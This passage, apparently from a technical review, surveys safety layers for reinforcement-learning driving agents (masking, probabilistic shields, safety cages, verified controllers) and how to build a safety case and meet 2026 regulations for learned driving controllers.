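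This may be because the limit on lane changes relies on a forecast of the agent's own behaviour. An agent trained without limits may plan so many lane changes that the veto rejects all of them.

The constrained method also learned from about 20,000 experiences taken from recordings of human drivers on German motorways. In light simulated traffic, the resulting agent performed as well as the one trained in simulation.

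The method's proof covers an idealised version that computes values exactly, not the version that uses a neural network. The network version still never carries out a forbidden lane change, but the safety test assumes that other vehicles keep a constant speed and that staying in lane is always safe. It relies on SUMO's own controller to keep the distance to the car in front.

### Masking by the probability of a collision

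Other drivers are unpredictable, so a rule that allows no risk may forbid every action. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) instead allow actions whose risk is small enough. Their agent turns left at a junction without traffic lights, where it may meet a car and a pedestrian. Before training, they use probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely a system is to meet a requirement.

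They divide positions into steps of 2 metres and speeds into steps of 1 or 2 metres per second. For each state and action on this grid, they calculate the highest achievable probability of completing the turn without a collision:

P(s, a) = Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · max P(s′, a′)

P, the probability of reaching the destination without a collision, is 1 at the destination and 0 after a collision. The equation for P has the same form as the one for Q-values, with a probability in place of the return. The DQN may choose only actions with P above 0.9999, both in training and afterwards. If no action meets this threshold, the car takes the action with the highest P, or brakes hard when both another car and a pedestrian are present.

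The table shows the share of 10,000 simulated turns that ended in a collision, followed by the average number of time steps per turn.

| Policy | One pedestrian | One car | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among allowed actions | 0.00%; 77 | 0.00%; 76 | 0.00%; 87 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.05%; 42 | 2.18%; 27 | 3.62%; 42 |
| DQN without a mask | 0.63%; 23 | 0.20%; 15 | 0.96%; 22 |
| DQN with the mask | 0.00%; 17 | 0.00%; 22 | 0.00%; 28 |

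With the mask, even random choices caused no collisions, so the mask alone provided the safety. The DQN cut the time for the hardest task from 87 steps to 28. Raising the collision penalty of the unmasked DQN did not replace the mask, because at a penalty of 5, with a reward of 1 for completing the turn, the car never set off.

The 0.9999 threshold applies to each decision separately, although Bouton and colleagues present it as a guarantee for the trained policy. P is calculated as if the car will follow the safest policy after the current action, but the DQN may take some of the permitted risk at every step. If each of 28 decisions carried the full 0.01% risk, the risk for the turn would be about 0.28%. The actual risk appears much lower, since 10,000 simulated turns without a collision put the upper 95% confidence limit at 0.03%.

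The calculation also requires a model that does not underestimate how dangerously other road users behave. In these tests, the simulated road users followed the model's assumed rules, and the agent knew the other car's route. For the task with both a car and a pedestrian, the mask combined a separate calculation for each and did not account for how the car and pedestrian affect each other.

### Safety cages

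A rule-based safety cage overrides the learned controller only when a simple measure of danger crosses a threshold. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah, 2021) uses two such measures for a car following another, the time to collision and the time headway, which is the gap divided by the following car's speed. If the two cars drive 5 metres apart at the same speed, the time to collision has no finite value because the gap isn't closing, but the short headway still shows the danger.

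Headway and time to collision each set a minimum braking level, and the car applies the higher minimum unless the agent chooses to brake harder. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second, 30 metres behind another travelling at 15 metres per second. The headway is 1.2 seconds, which requires at least 40% of full braking. The time to collision is 3 seconds, which requires none. The car therefore brakes at 40%, or more if the agent chooses a higher level.

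Kuutti and colleagues' agent is an actor-critic with continuous control, not a DQN. In 5,000 training episodes, it crashed 30 times without the safety cages and never with them.

The cages guarantee a minimum amount of braking but not a safe distance. The headway rule takes effect only below 1.6 seconds, or 40 metres at 25 metres per second. With the braking limits assumed earlier, the car would have needed a gap of 71 metres to be safe.

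*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* (Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues, 2019) applied a similar rule to a double DQN on a three-lane motorway. When the gap was too short for the closing speed, the rule overrode the agent's action and made the car maintain speed, brake or brake hard. The car still collided, more often in denser traffic.

### Controllers with a proof

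Engineers can also prove that a controller is safe in a mathematical model and let the agent choose only among the actions that the controller allows. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) applies this method to a car that follows another, using tabular Q-learning. A theorem prover derives two checks from the proof, one for whether the controller would allow an action and one for whether the cars' last movement agreed with the model. The agent is limited to allowed actions as long as the movement agrees with the model. Otherwise the proof no longer applies, and the agent may use any action.

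The theorem states that no collision occurs, during or after training, if the model is accurate. Fulton and Platzer tested the trained agents from 12,848 starting states. The ordinary Q-learning agent crashed when started from 10,492 of them, and the protected agent never crashed.

Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, account for more than a single car in front. As the car drives, their safety layer calculates every position that other vehicles could reach within 2 seconds if they obey traffic rules and physical limits. It then changes the agent's plan as little as possible so that the car avoids these positions and ends in a state from which it can stay safe indefinitely. The authors call this "legal safety" because it holds only if others obey the law. Their agent uses PPO, but the layer works with any learning method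 that uses continuous actions.

They also review the safety layers of earlier driving agents. Among the DQN agents, they say only one, for motorway lane changes, guarantees safety for an unlimited time. Three for junctions guarantee safety with a certain probability. Several others guarantee nothing, for instance because their safety layers rely on the assumption that vehicles keep a constant speed or that braking at a junction is always safe.

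### Eleven networks and a table of safe actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, which reported the 91.4% collision rate for a plain DQN, combines safe distances, a structured reward and several networks to improve on that DQN. Yan and colleagues' method first checks whether the car is a safe distance from four vehicles, those in front and behind in the current lane and in the neighbouring lane. The four yes-or-no results select a row in a table that lists which of four actions are allowed: speed up, slow down, keep speed and change lane.

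The reward comes from a reward machine, a small state diagram that determines what the agent earns. Its four states are keeping or changing lanes, each with safe or unsafe distances. In the safe states, the agent earns more the closer it drives to its target speed, and in the unsafe states it earns nothing.

One DQN chooses among all four actions. If the table rejects its choice, a second DQN, trained without that action, chooses instead. If that choice is also rejected, a third DQN, trained without either rejected action, chooses. Covering every case requires 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 networks. A simple veto would fall back on the first network's second choice, but the value of that choice may depend on taking the rejected action later.

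The table below gives collision rates in CARLA. The ordinary veto tests actions in order of their Q-values. In the expert takeover, a hand-written driving model replaces unsafe actions.

| Task | Plain DQN | Ordinary veto | Expert takeover | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 91.4% | 0% | 10.9% | 0% |
| Merging | 2.7% | 0% | 51.8% | 0% |
| Exiting | 37.9% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Two lanes, forced lane changes | 95.0% | 62.0% | 21.9% | 7.1% |
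| Merging, forced lane changes | 38.0% | 10.3% | 14.7% | 4.6% |
| Exiting, forced lane changes | 72.5% | 33.4% | 24.9% | 7.3% |

In ordinary traffic, the veto alone removed almost all collisions. The extra networks helped when other drivers forced their way into another lane. On a three-lane road, such drivers still raised the combined method's collision rate from zero to 13.4%. Merging was far more dangerous with the expert takeover than with the plain DQN, so replacing a learned decision with a hand-written one is not always safer.

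Yan and colleagues then removed one component at a time on the two-lane road with forced lane changes. The collision rate rose from 7.1% to 12.9% without the reward machine, 61.2% without the extra networks, and 62.3% without a set of conversion rules. One of these rules counts a vehicle close to the lane line as in both lanes. Without it, the distance check can probably miss a car halfway through cutting in, so the quality of the check affected safety as much as the learning did.

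These results come from slow traffic, and the layer gets the exact positions and speeds of other vehicles from the simulator. At its top speed of 10 metres per second, the car can stop in about 8 metres, and it detects vehicles up to 50 metres away. At 25 metres per second, it would need 52 metres to stop, even with no reaction time.

### Rule-breaking drivers and sensor errors

A driver who cuts in can make a safe gap unsafe within a second, even if an earlier check found a safe distance to the previous car in front. Predicting more kinds of behaviour helps. Wang and Althoff compare their method with one that assumes only that the cars ahead may brake as hard as possible. In an example from recorded motorway traffic, both predictions were sound for 0.4 seconds, but after 1 second only Wang and Althoff's included the position of a car that had changed lanes.

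This protection still covers only lawful driving. When Wang and Althoff gave the protected car random actions in 2,816 scenarios from recorded motorway traffic, it caused no collisions, but other vehicles caused collisions in 11.5% of scenarios. The other vehicles probably repeated their recorded journeys without reacting to the car, which would inflate this figure. For collisions that other vehicles would cause, Wang and Althoff add an emergency planner, which brakes or accelerates fully to avoid the collision or reduce its severity.

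To handle unexpected behaviour, Baheri and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict the next few states and penalised the DQN when a predicted state broke the distance rule. This significantly reduced collisions but did not eliminate them.

Sensor errors can make a correct rule accept an unsafe gap. If the car in front is doing 23 metres per second but the sensors report 25, the layer accepts a gap of 71 metres when 77 are required. Fulton and Platzer simulated errors by shifting the relative position of the cars in 5% of steps, and the protected agent, which had not crashed before, crashed from between three and seven starting states. They then rewarded the agent for returning to conditions that matched the model. With shifts in half of all steps, this reduced the crashes only from 41 to 34.

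A more direct remedy is to include the error in the calculation. Wang and Althoff allow for an uncertainty of 0.1 metres in the car's own position and 0.1 metres per second in its speed. Late information counts as extra reaction time, and half a second of delay raises the 71 metres to 87. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) builds shields that guarantee the car avoids a collision however the other car brakes or accelerates, even when observations arrive late. As the delay grows, these shields intervene earlier and for longer.

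### No safe action, and abrupt switching

Sometimes every action on the list fails the test. In Yan and colleagues' table, this happens when the vehicles in front and behind are both too close and the next lane is not clear. The car then keeps its current speed, which avoids provoking a collision from behind but doesn't address the risk of hitting the car in front. One driving agent reviewed in *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) hands over to adaptive cruise control when no safe action is left.

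It is better to keep the car from reaching a state where it has no safe action left. Wang and Althoff's layer accepts a plan only if it ends in a state with a safe continuation. If the layer finds no new plan at the next update, the car keeps following the previous one, which the layer has already checked.

These checks take a lot of computation. The layer needed 473 milliseconds on average, although the car was supposed to replan every 400. Wang and Althoff expect to speed it up by removing the slower parts of their software. Calculating the allowed actions in advance avoids the delay but limits how large the problem can be. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the shield for two lanes at fixed speed had a size of 358 and took 0.1 seconds to compute. With three lanes and variable speed, the size was 232,216 and the computation took 50 seconds.

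A layer that switches on and off can also make the car jerk. In *Towards Responsible AI*, the shields switched on and off within a single run, particularly when delays were long. Yan and colleagues used a set of similar networks partly to avoid sudden changes between a learned policy and a different kind of controller, but their measures of success do not include jerk. Kuutti and colleagues' cages brake harder gradually as the gap closes, which should soften most interventions. However, the minimum braking jumps from zero to 20% when the headway falls below 1.6 seconds.

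### Agents that lean on the layer

An agent that always trains behind a safety layer never experiences the results of the actions that the layer rejects. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that the DQN's values are inaccurate in the states that the mask keeps the car from entering. This does no harm while the mask works, but if the mask fails, the car depends on values that training has never corrected.

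Recording the experience incorrectly makes this worse. Suppose the agent chooses to pull out and the safety layer brakes instead. If the replay buffer stores "pull out" with the harmless result of braking, the agent learns that pulling out is safe. Baheri and colleagues store the rejected action with a large negative reward and draw half of each training batch from a buffer of dangerous experiences.

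Testing an agent with the safety layer switched off shows how much it depends on the layer. Kuutti and colleagues tested each agent for ten simulated hours with their safety cages switched off. The agent trained with cages had no collisions, and its shortest headway was 1.69 seconds, compared with 1.53 for one trained without them. When the network was deliberately small, the agent trained without cages crashed in all 120 tests, while the one trained with them crashed in none. The agents trained with cages had learned from them instead of relying on them, possibly because each intervention in training lowered their score by 0.1 points. No tests with the cages switched off show whether these agents would have driven as well without that penalty.

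### Cars too timid to move

A strict rule can prevent collisions by blocking the manoeuvre altogether. To move into a lane where everyone drives at 25 metres per second, the car needs 71 metres in front of it and, if the driver behind has the same limits, 71 metres behind it. A 5-metre car therefore needs a gap of 147 metres. Drivers who keep a two-second distance leave only 50 metres, so the layer would reject every lane change into such traffic.

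Safety checks can stop a car from completing its task. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026), a car tries to join a group of automated vehicles that drive closely together. A safety layer allowed the lane change only if the time to collision was at least 2 seconds. This cut collisions to 0.1% or less, but the car abandoned the manoeuvre in the cases that had previously ended in a collision. Fulton and Platzer's protected agent braked so often that it lost the car in front from 96% of starting states. With Yan and colleagues' expert takeover, the car avoided collisions in 97.8% of exit episodes but reached the exit in only 0.1%.

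Krasowski points out that a safety rule has to be precise, because with a loose one, standing still may be the only action the safety layer can verify at a city junction. Accepting a small, stated risk also helps, as in Bouton and colleagues' mask, and training the agent for the actions the layer still allows may help too. Yan and colleagues' combined method reached the exit in 80.2% of episodes, compared with 42.3% for the ordinary veto, and both had almost no collisions.

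## Building the safety case for a learned driving controller

A manufacturer that wants to put a learned controller on the road must convince people outside the development team, such as a regulator, that the car is safe enough. A safety case does this with claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. "The car does not pull out in front of faster traffic" is a claim. Tests in which the rear sensors detected every vehicle within 100 metres are evidence. The argument is that the safety layer blocks a lane change when a detected vehicle is too close, and that 100 metres is far enough at the speeds people drive on this road.

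Keeping a safety case's claim, argument and evidence separate makes its weaknesses easier to find. For example, the sensor tests may be flawless but the claim still false, because some drivers go faster than the argument assumes.

### A short safety case for a lane-change DQN

Suppose a DQN decides once a second whether a car stays in its lane, moves left or moves right. Conventional software steers and controls the distance to the car in front, and a safety layer checks the gaps before every lane change. The figures in this example are invented.

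The safety case begins with the permitted conditions, which regulators call the operational design domain. The car drives at 90 km/h on dry motorways with a speed limit of 130 km/h, in daylight and away from roadworks. Its sensors detect vehicles up to 100 metres behind it.

That range needs a justification. If another car approaches u metres per second faster, and its driver takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by

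u + u² / 8

metres before the speeds match. A car at the speed limit needs 27 metres and a car at 178 km/h needs about 100. The speeding car in Hoel and colleagues' overtaking test, at 55 metres per second, needs 143. It could be out of sensor range when the lane change begins and still hit the car.

The main claim is that fewer than one lane change in 100,000 ends in a collision. If the car changes lanes every 5 km, this limit equals one lane-change collision per 500,000 km. The human drivers in the Waymo comparison had one police-reported crash of any kind per 396,000 km, so a car at the limit could have few other crashes before exceeding the human rate. By the rule of three, supporting the claim with 95% confidence requires 300,000 independent lane changes without a collision.

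| Hazard | Requirement | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faster car approaches from behind | Change lanes only if the gap exceeds the calculated distance plus the sensor error | Proof of the layer's rule; track tests of the rear sensors | Drivers above 178 km/h; motorcycles that the sensors detect late |
| The car ahead in the new lane brakes | Keep at least 71 metres at equal speeds | Proof; measurements of the car's own braking | Worn tyres; a car ahead that stops by hitting something |
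| Another car moves into the same gap | Count a vehicle near a lane line as being in both lanes | Simulated cut-ins, with driver models absent from training | Two cars that start moving at the same moment |
| The car wavers between lanes | Start at most one lane change in 10 seconds | Simulations with realistic sensor errors | Danger that appears halfway through a change |
| The car enters roadworks | Stop changing lanes and hand over control | Tests of roadworks detection | Missing or damaged signs |

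The manufacturer can shrink some gaps by narrowing the permitted conditions, such as by ruling out lane changes in dense traffic, where two cars are more likely to move into the same space. For the rest, it has to argue in the safety case that the danger is rare enough to accept. It also has to justify the list of hazards, since no test result reveals a hazard that nobody thought of.

Most of the evidence in the table concerns the sensors and the safety layer. The safety case also needs evidence about the DQN, and gathering it starts well before the final tests.

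### AMLAS-RL, stage by stage

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building safety arguments about machine-learning components. It was designed for supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

The case study is a small simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in eight unsafe zones. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step. The learning algorithm is DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions, but a team could follow the same stages for a DQN.

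1. **Safety scoping.** Engineers describe the system and its surroundings, look for hazards and assign safety requirements to the learned component. The vehicle must reach the goal before its energy runs out with a probability of at least 0.6, spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and collide with a probability of at most 0.1.
2. **Safety requirements.** Engineers translate these requirements into terms that the developers of the learner can use. An object detector would get limits on missed objects and false alarms. The vehicle's requirements stay as they are, because the learner controls all of its movement. The team flags the limits on collisions and unsafe zones, since both can conflict with reaching the goal.
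3. **Data management.** A supervised learner gets a dataset at this stage, but a reinforcement learner generates its own data. The team therefore writes a training plan and an internal test plan, and checks that the simulator is accurate and covers the intended surroundings. An independent team writes a verification plan and keeps it from the developers.
4. **Model learning.** The developers write the reward, train the agent and run the internal tests. Here the agent earns reward for getting closer to the goal and loses 0.1 in an unsafe zone and 10 in a collision.
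5. **Verification.** The independent team runs its own tests. Besides random trials, these include 250 trials that start 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the controller and test the complete system in realistic missions. They log the sequence of states before each error, because a single state may not explain it.

| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
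|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verification, 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verification, 250 trials near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Model checking, based on 5,000 trials | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed the random tests but failed near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3. The vehicle never reached stage 6. The independent team found a weakness that the developers' tests had missed, which is a good reason to keep the verification plan secret.

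The passes and failures are less certain than they appear. With 500 trials, a success rate of 60.8% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below the required 60%. Similarly, a vehicle that meets the requirement could still score the 57.6% measured near the obstacle. If the true rate is 60.4%, it takes about 40,000 trials to show with 95% confidence that it exceeds 60%.

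The limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the team reports averages, which don't show whether each mission stayed within the limit. An average of 15.5 could come from a vehicle that spends no steps in unsafe zones on half its missions and 31 on the other half.

The model checking has a different limitation: its states leave out direction, so a vehicle heading for the obstacle looks the same as one driving away from it. Each state includes only the vehicle's status, its remaining energy and its distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones. The team estimates from 5,000 trials how likely each state is to follow another, and uses those estimates to calculate the probability of success.

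The published formulas also swap the codes for "collided" and "reached the goal". As written, they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that the formulas used in the checks were correct, but a model checker would not catch such a mistake, because it verifies whatever property it is given.

### Arguments from rewards and from ensembles

AMLAS-RL gathers its evidence mainly before deployment, whereas *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) considers a system that keeps learning while in use. The AMLAS-RL paper presents its method as a more concrete alternative to Bragg and Habli's argument.

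Bragg and Habli's top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Four claims support it: the current configuration is safe, the system can change its behaviour in response to rewards and costs without creating a new hazard, it can otherwise move safely to a fail-safe state, and that state is safe. The rewards and costs determine what the system will become. Overly protective costs take away the benefit of learning, while lenient ones increase the risk. The system also needs to monitor for signs of approaching danger, because accident statistics are only available after accidents have happened.

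The argument leaves the evidence for these claims to later work. For a DQN, the claim about safe changes is probably the hardest to support. Policy churn means that even one update can change the preferred action in many states, and a well-designed reward does not ensure that these changes are harmless. Freezing the weights before sale makes the problem manageable, because the claim then covers only the manufacturer's software updates, each of which engineers can test before release.

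A frozen network can still encounter a situation that its training did not cover. In *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, Eilers, Burton and colleagues argue that a monitor outside the controller can reduce this risk. The monitor lets several trained agents vote on the next action and calculates the variance of the vote counts, which is lower when the agents disagree. If ten agents choose among four actions, a unanimous vote has a variance of 18.75 and a five-to-five split has a variance of 6.25.

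Agents can also disagree because two actions are equally good, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right. To filter out these cases, the monitor replaces the unfamiliar obstacle with a familiar one, repeats the vote and compares the two votes.

Eilers and colleagues tested this on a 10-by-10 grid, with the agent and an unfamiliar obstacle in every possible position. The probability of an undetected hazard was 4.2% without a monitor, 0.39% with the simple vote and 0.25% with the comparison. If the safety case required less than 0.3%, only the comparison would pass. Both monitors raised false alarms about 11% of the time. At that rate, a car making one decision a second would have a false alarm about every nine seconds.

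The comparison replaces the unfamiliar obstacle, so that obstacle must be identified first, which is a large part of the monitor's job. The results also assume that the agent avoids the obstacle after every correct alarm. Eilers and colleagues use the term "defeaters" for the ways a safety argument can fail. Those they list include an incomplete description of the surroundings, tests that miss rare cases, and overlooked causes of failure. They conclude that certification would need further work on more realistic tasks.

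### Why a Q-value is not a collision probability

A DQN calculates a Q-value for every action, but an assessor cannot use these values alone as evidence of safety because each one combines risk, delay and reward in a single number. Suppose a completed manoeuvre earns a reward of +10, a crash earns −100, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and there are no other rewards. Even if a Q-value of about 7.8 is perfectly accurate, the assessor cannot tell whether it means a 98% chance of immediate success and a 2% chance of an immediate crash, or certain success after 25 more decisions.

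Separate risk estimates, such as SafeDQN's, are closer to crash probabilities than Q-values are, but they are also learned by bootstrapping. Engineers would have to check their calibration. For example, about one in a hundred actions with an estimated crash risk of 1% should lead to a crash. For risks near one in 100,000, this check takes about as many episodes as measuring the crash rate directly. Q-values are more useful for choosing what to test, such as states where the two best actions have nearly the same value.

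### What to retest after an update

A collision rate measured with one checkpoint is weak evidence about the next checkpoint's rate. The safety case therefore has to identify the exact network that engineers tested and everything else that affects which action the car takes. For example, suppose the network assigns a value of 8.31 to staying in lane and 8.29 to moving left. If the car's chip rounds both to 8.3, the tie-breaking rule determines the action, and the car may do something it never did in the tests.

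Because all states share the same weights, adding examples of motorway exits may also change how the car overtakes, and a test that covers only exits would miss that change.

| Change | What to repeat | What can carry over |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | All tests of the policy, including dangerous scenes and searches for failures; how often the layer intervenes | Sensor tests; the layer's proof, if its rule, inputs and actions are unchanged |
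| New reward or list of actions | The above, plus a review of hazards and requirements | Sensor tests |
| New sensors or detection software | Sensor tests, the layer's error margins, uncertainty limits and all driving tests | The layer's proof, if the new errors stay within its margins |
| New safety-layer settings | The layer's proof and all driving tests | Sensor tests |
| New roads or weather | The hazard list, the layer's assumptions, and sensor and driving tests for the new conditions | Results for the old conditions, if the software is unchanged |

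A repeatable simulator can save some of this work. If the new network makes the same decisions as the old one throughout an episode, the outcome is the same and engineers need not rerun it. If each episode has 40 decisions and 1% of decisions differ at random, about a third of episodes contain a changed decision and would need to be rerun. If 5% differ, 87% of episodes would. The final test still needs new episodes, as it does when engineers choose between checkpoints.

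### What formal analysis of the network adds

Tests check individual states, while formal analysis can cover every state within a region. One method replaces each input with an interval, such as a gap between 58 and 62 metres, and calculates the lowest and highest possible value of every unit in the network, layer by layer. Suppose the calculated value of staying in lane ranges from 8.1 to 8.6 in this region, and that of moving left from 7.2 to 7.9. A measurement error within the region then cannot make the agent move left.

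If the upper limit for moving left were 8.3, the result would be inconclusive, because the calculated ranges can be wider than the real ones. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, simple interval arithmetic gives x − x a range from −1 to 1, although x − x is always 0.

This analysis proves that a decision is stable, which is useful against wavering, but a network that consistently makes the car pull out in front of lorries would also pass. Ruling out collisions requires adding a model of how the car and the traffic move, and the result then depends on that model, as a safety layer's proof does.

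In *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022) use reachability analysis, which calculates where a robot could end up, to check its safety on each task when its observations are inaccurate. They then combine the results into an overall reliability figure according to how often each task occurs, and demonstrate the method on real robots.

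How often each situation occurs can matter as much as what is proved about it. Suppose the analysis puts the chance of failure at 0.01% for an ordinary lane change and 2% when another car cuts in. If cut-ins affect 1% of lane changes, the overall failure rate is 0.03%. If they affect 3%, it is 0.07%, even though the network and the results for each situation are the same.

### Can the safety layer carry the argument?

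A verified safety layer makes the safety case much simpler. If the layer blocks every action that could cause a collision, the car is safe whatever the DQN proposes, and the manufacturer does not have to explain the network. Bouton and colleagues' results support this argument, since even random choices among the actions their mask allowed caused no collisions. The proof also still holds after retraining, which is very useful when every update can change the policy.

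The opposing view is that the learner needs its own evidence because the safety layer's assumptions can fail. Yan and colleagues' combined method collided when other drivers forced their way in, and Fulton and Platzer's protected agent crashed when its measurements were wrong.

A simple calculation shows how much evidence the learner needs. If the layer prevents every collision while its assumptions hold, then

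collision rate = P(an assumption fails) × P(collision, if one fails)

The lane-change case allows one collision in 100,000 lane changes. If an assumption fails in one lane change out of 1,000, the car may collide in at most 1% of those lane changes. By the rule of three, showing this takes 300 tests without a collision, while testing the overall collision rate directly would take 300,000. But an assumption has to be broken in all 300 tests, for example by a driver who swerves or a sensor that reports the wrong speed.

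The safety layer is sufficient for the safety case if its assumptions fail less than once in 100,000 lane changes, because the learned controller would then stay within the collision limit even if it crashed every time they failed. Confirming this rate takes about 300,000 lane changes without an assumption failing. That may be feasible for a shuttle on a closed site, but it seems optimistic on a motorway, where drivers often cut in or brake unexpectedly.

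The failure rate also depends on the learned policy. A policy that often takes tight gaps spends more time in places where another driver's mistake breaks an assumption. Engineers therefore have to measure the rate with the policy that the car will use, and measure it again after retraining, even if the layer's proof still holds.

### What the rules require in December 2026

Three voluntary standards are relevant to this argument. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without any part failing, such as a camera missing a car in low sun. It applies to the vehicle's functions as a whole and includes some guidance on machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) deals directly with AI components in road vehicles, including their data and their safety argument. UL 4600, an American standard, requires a safety case for the complete autonomous product. It lists machine learning as a topic to address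 but does not prescribe a learning method.

UN Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems, is not yet in force. UN News (2026) reported on the new rules in June, and the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it will bind the countries that apply it, which are expected to include the EU and Japan. A parallel document, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is a template that the United States, China and others can turn into national law.

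Both UN texts require a safety case and a car at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the texts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring on the road than on tests with fixed pass marks. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose how to define the competent driver if they explain their method.

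These requirements apply to the whole driving system. The list of contents in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) has no separate heading for learning methods, so a DQN and a hand-written planner must meet the same basic requirements. UN News reports that virtual test environments must meet strict credibility criteria. This is particularly relevant to a DQN because nearly all published evidence on value-based driving agents comes from simulators.

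The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets rules for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU. It calls for documentation showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users. This too applies to the driving system, not specifically to how it learned.

The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, requires incident reports and sought in 2026 to renew those requirements in a streamlined form. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agency also began updating its voluntary guidance in July, may include a chapter on safety management, and will accept comments until July 2027. Neither measure requires a manufacturer to get a safety case approved before sale or to use a particular learning method.

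China has gone further with a mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, for cars, buses and lorries that drive themselves under some or most conditions (Levels 3 and 4). The industry ministry's statement, reprinted in Legal Daily's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), says that the standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and requires the vehicles to be at least as safe as one driven by a qualified and attentive driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this date applies to new vehicle types, and all types must comply from 1 July 2028.

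The ministry also requires a "safety file", which *自动驾驶技术的安全性如何？* (车市新探, 2026) equates with a safety case. Inspectors will check that the file is complete and robust, and independent laboratories will confirm the system's abilities on test tracks, on roads and in simulation. The standard covers the manufacturer's processes and the complete driving system. The ministry does not name any learning method in its statement.

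China is preparing more specific guidance on AI. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, lists six drafts open for comment until 10 December. They include documents on assessing the risks of automotive AI and on developing and testing end-to-end models, which turn sensor data directly into driving commands or trajectories. The guide also describes GB 44496-2024, a mandatory standard for vehicle software updates that has covered applications for new vehicle types since July 2026. The standard covers how manufacturers manage and test updates, so a retrained DQN sent to cars already on the road would come under general software rules.
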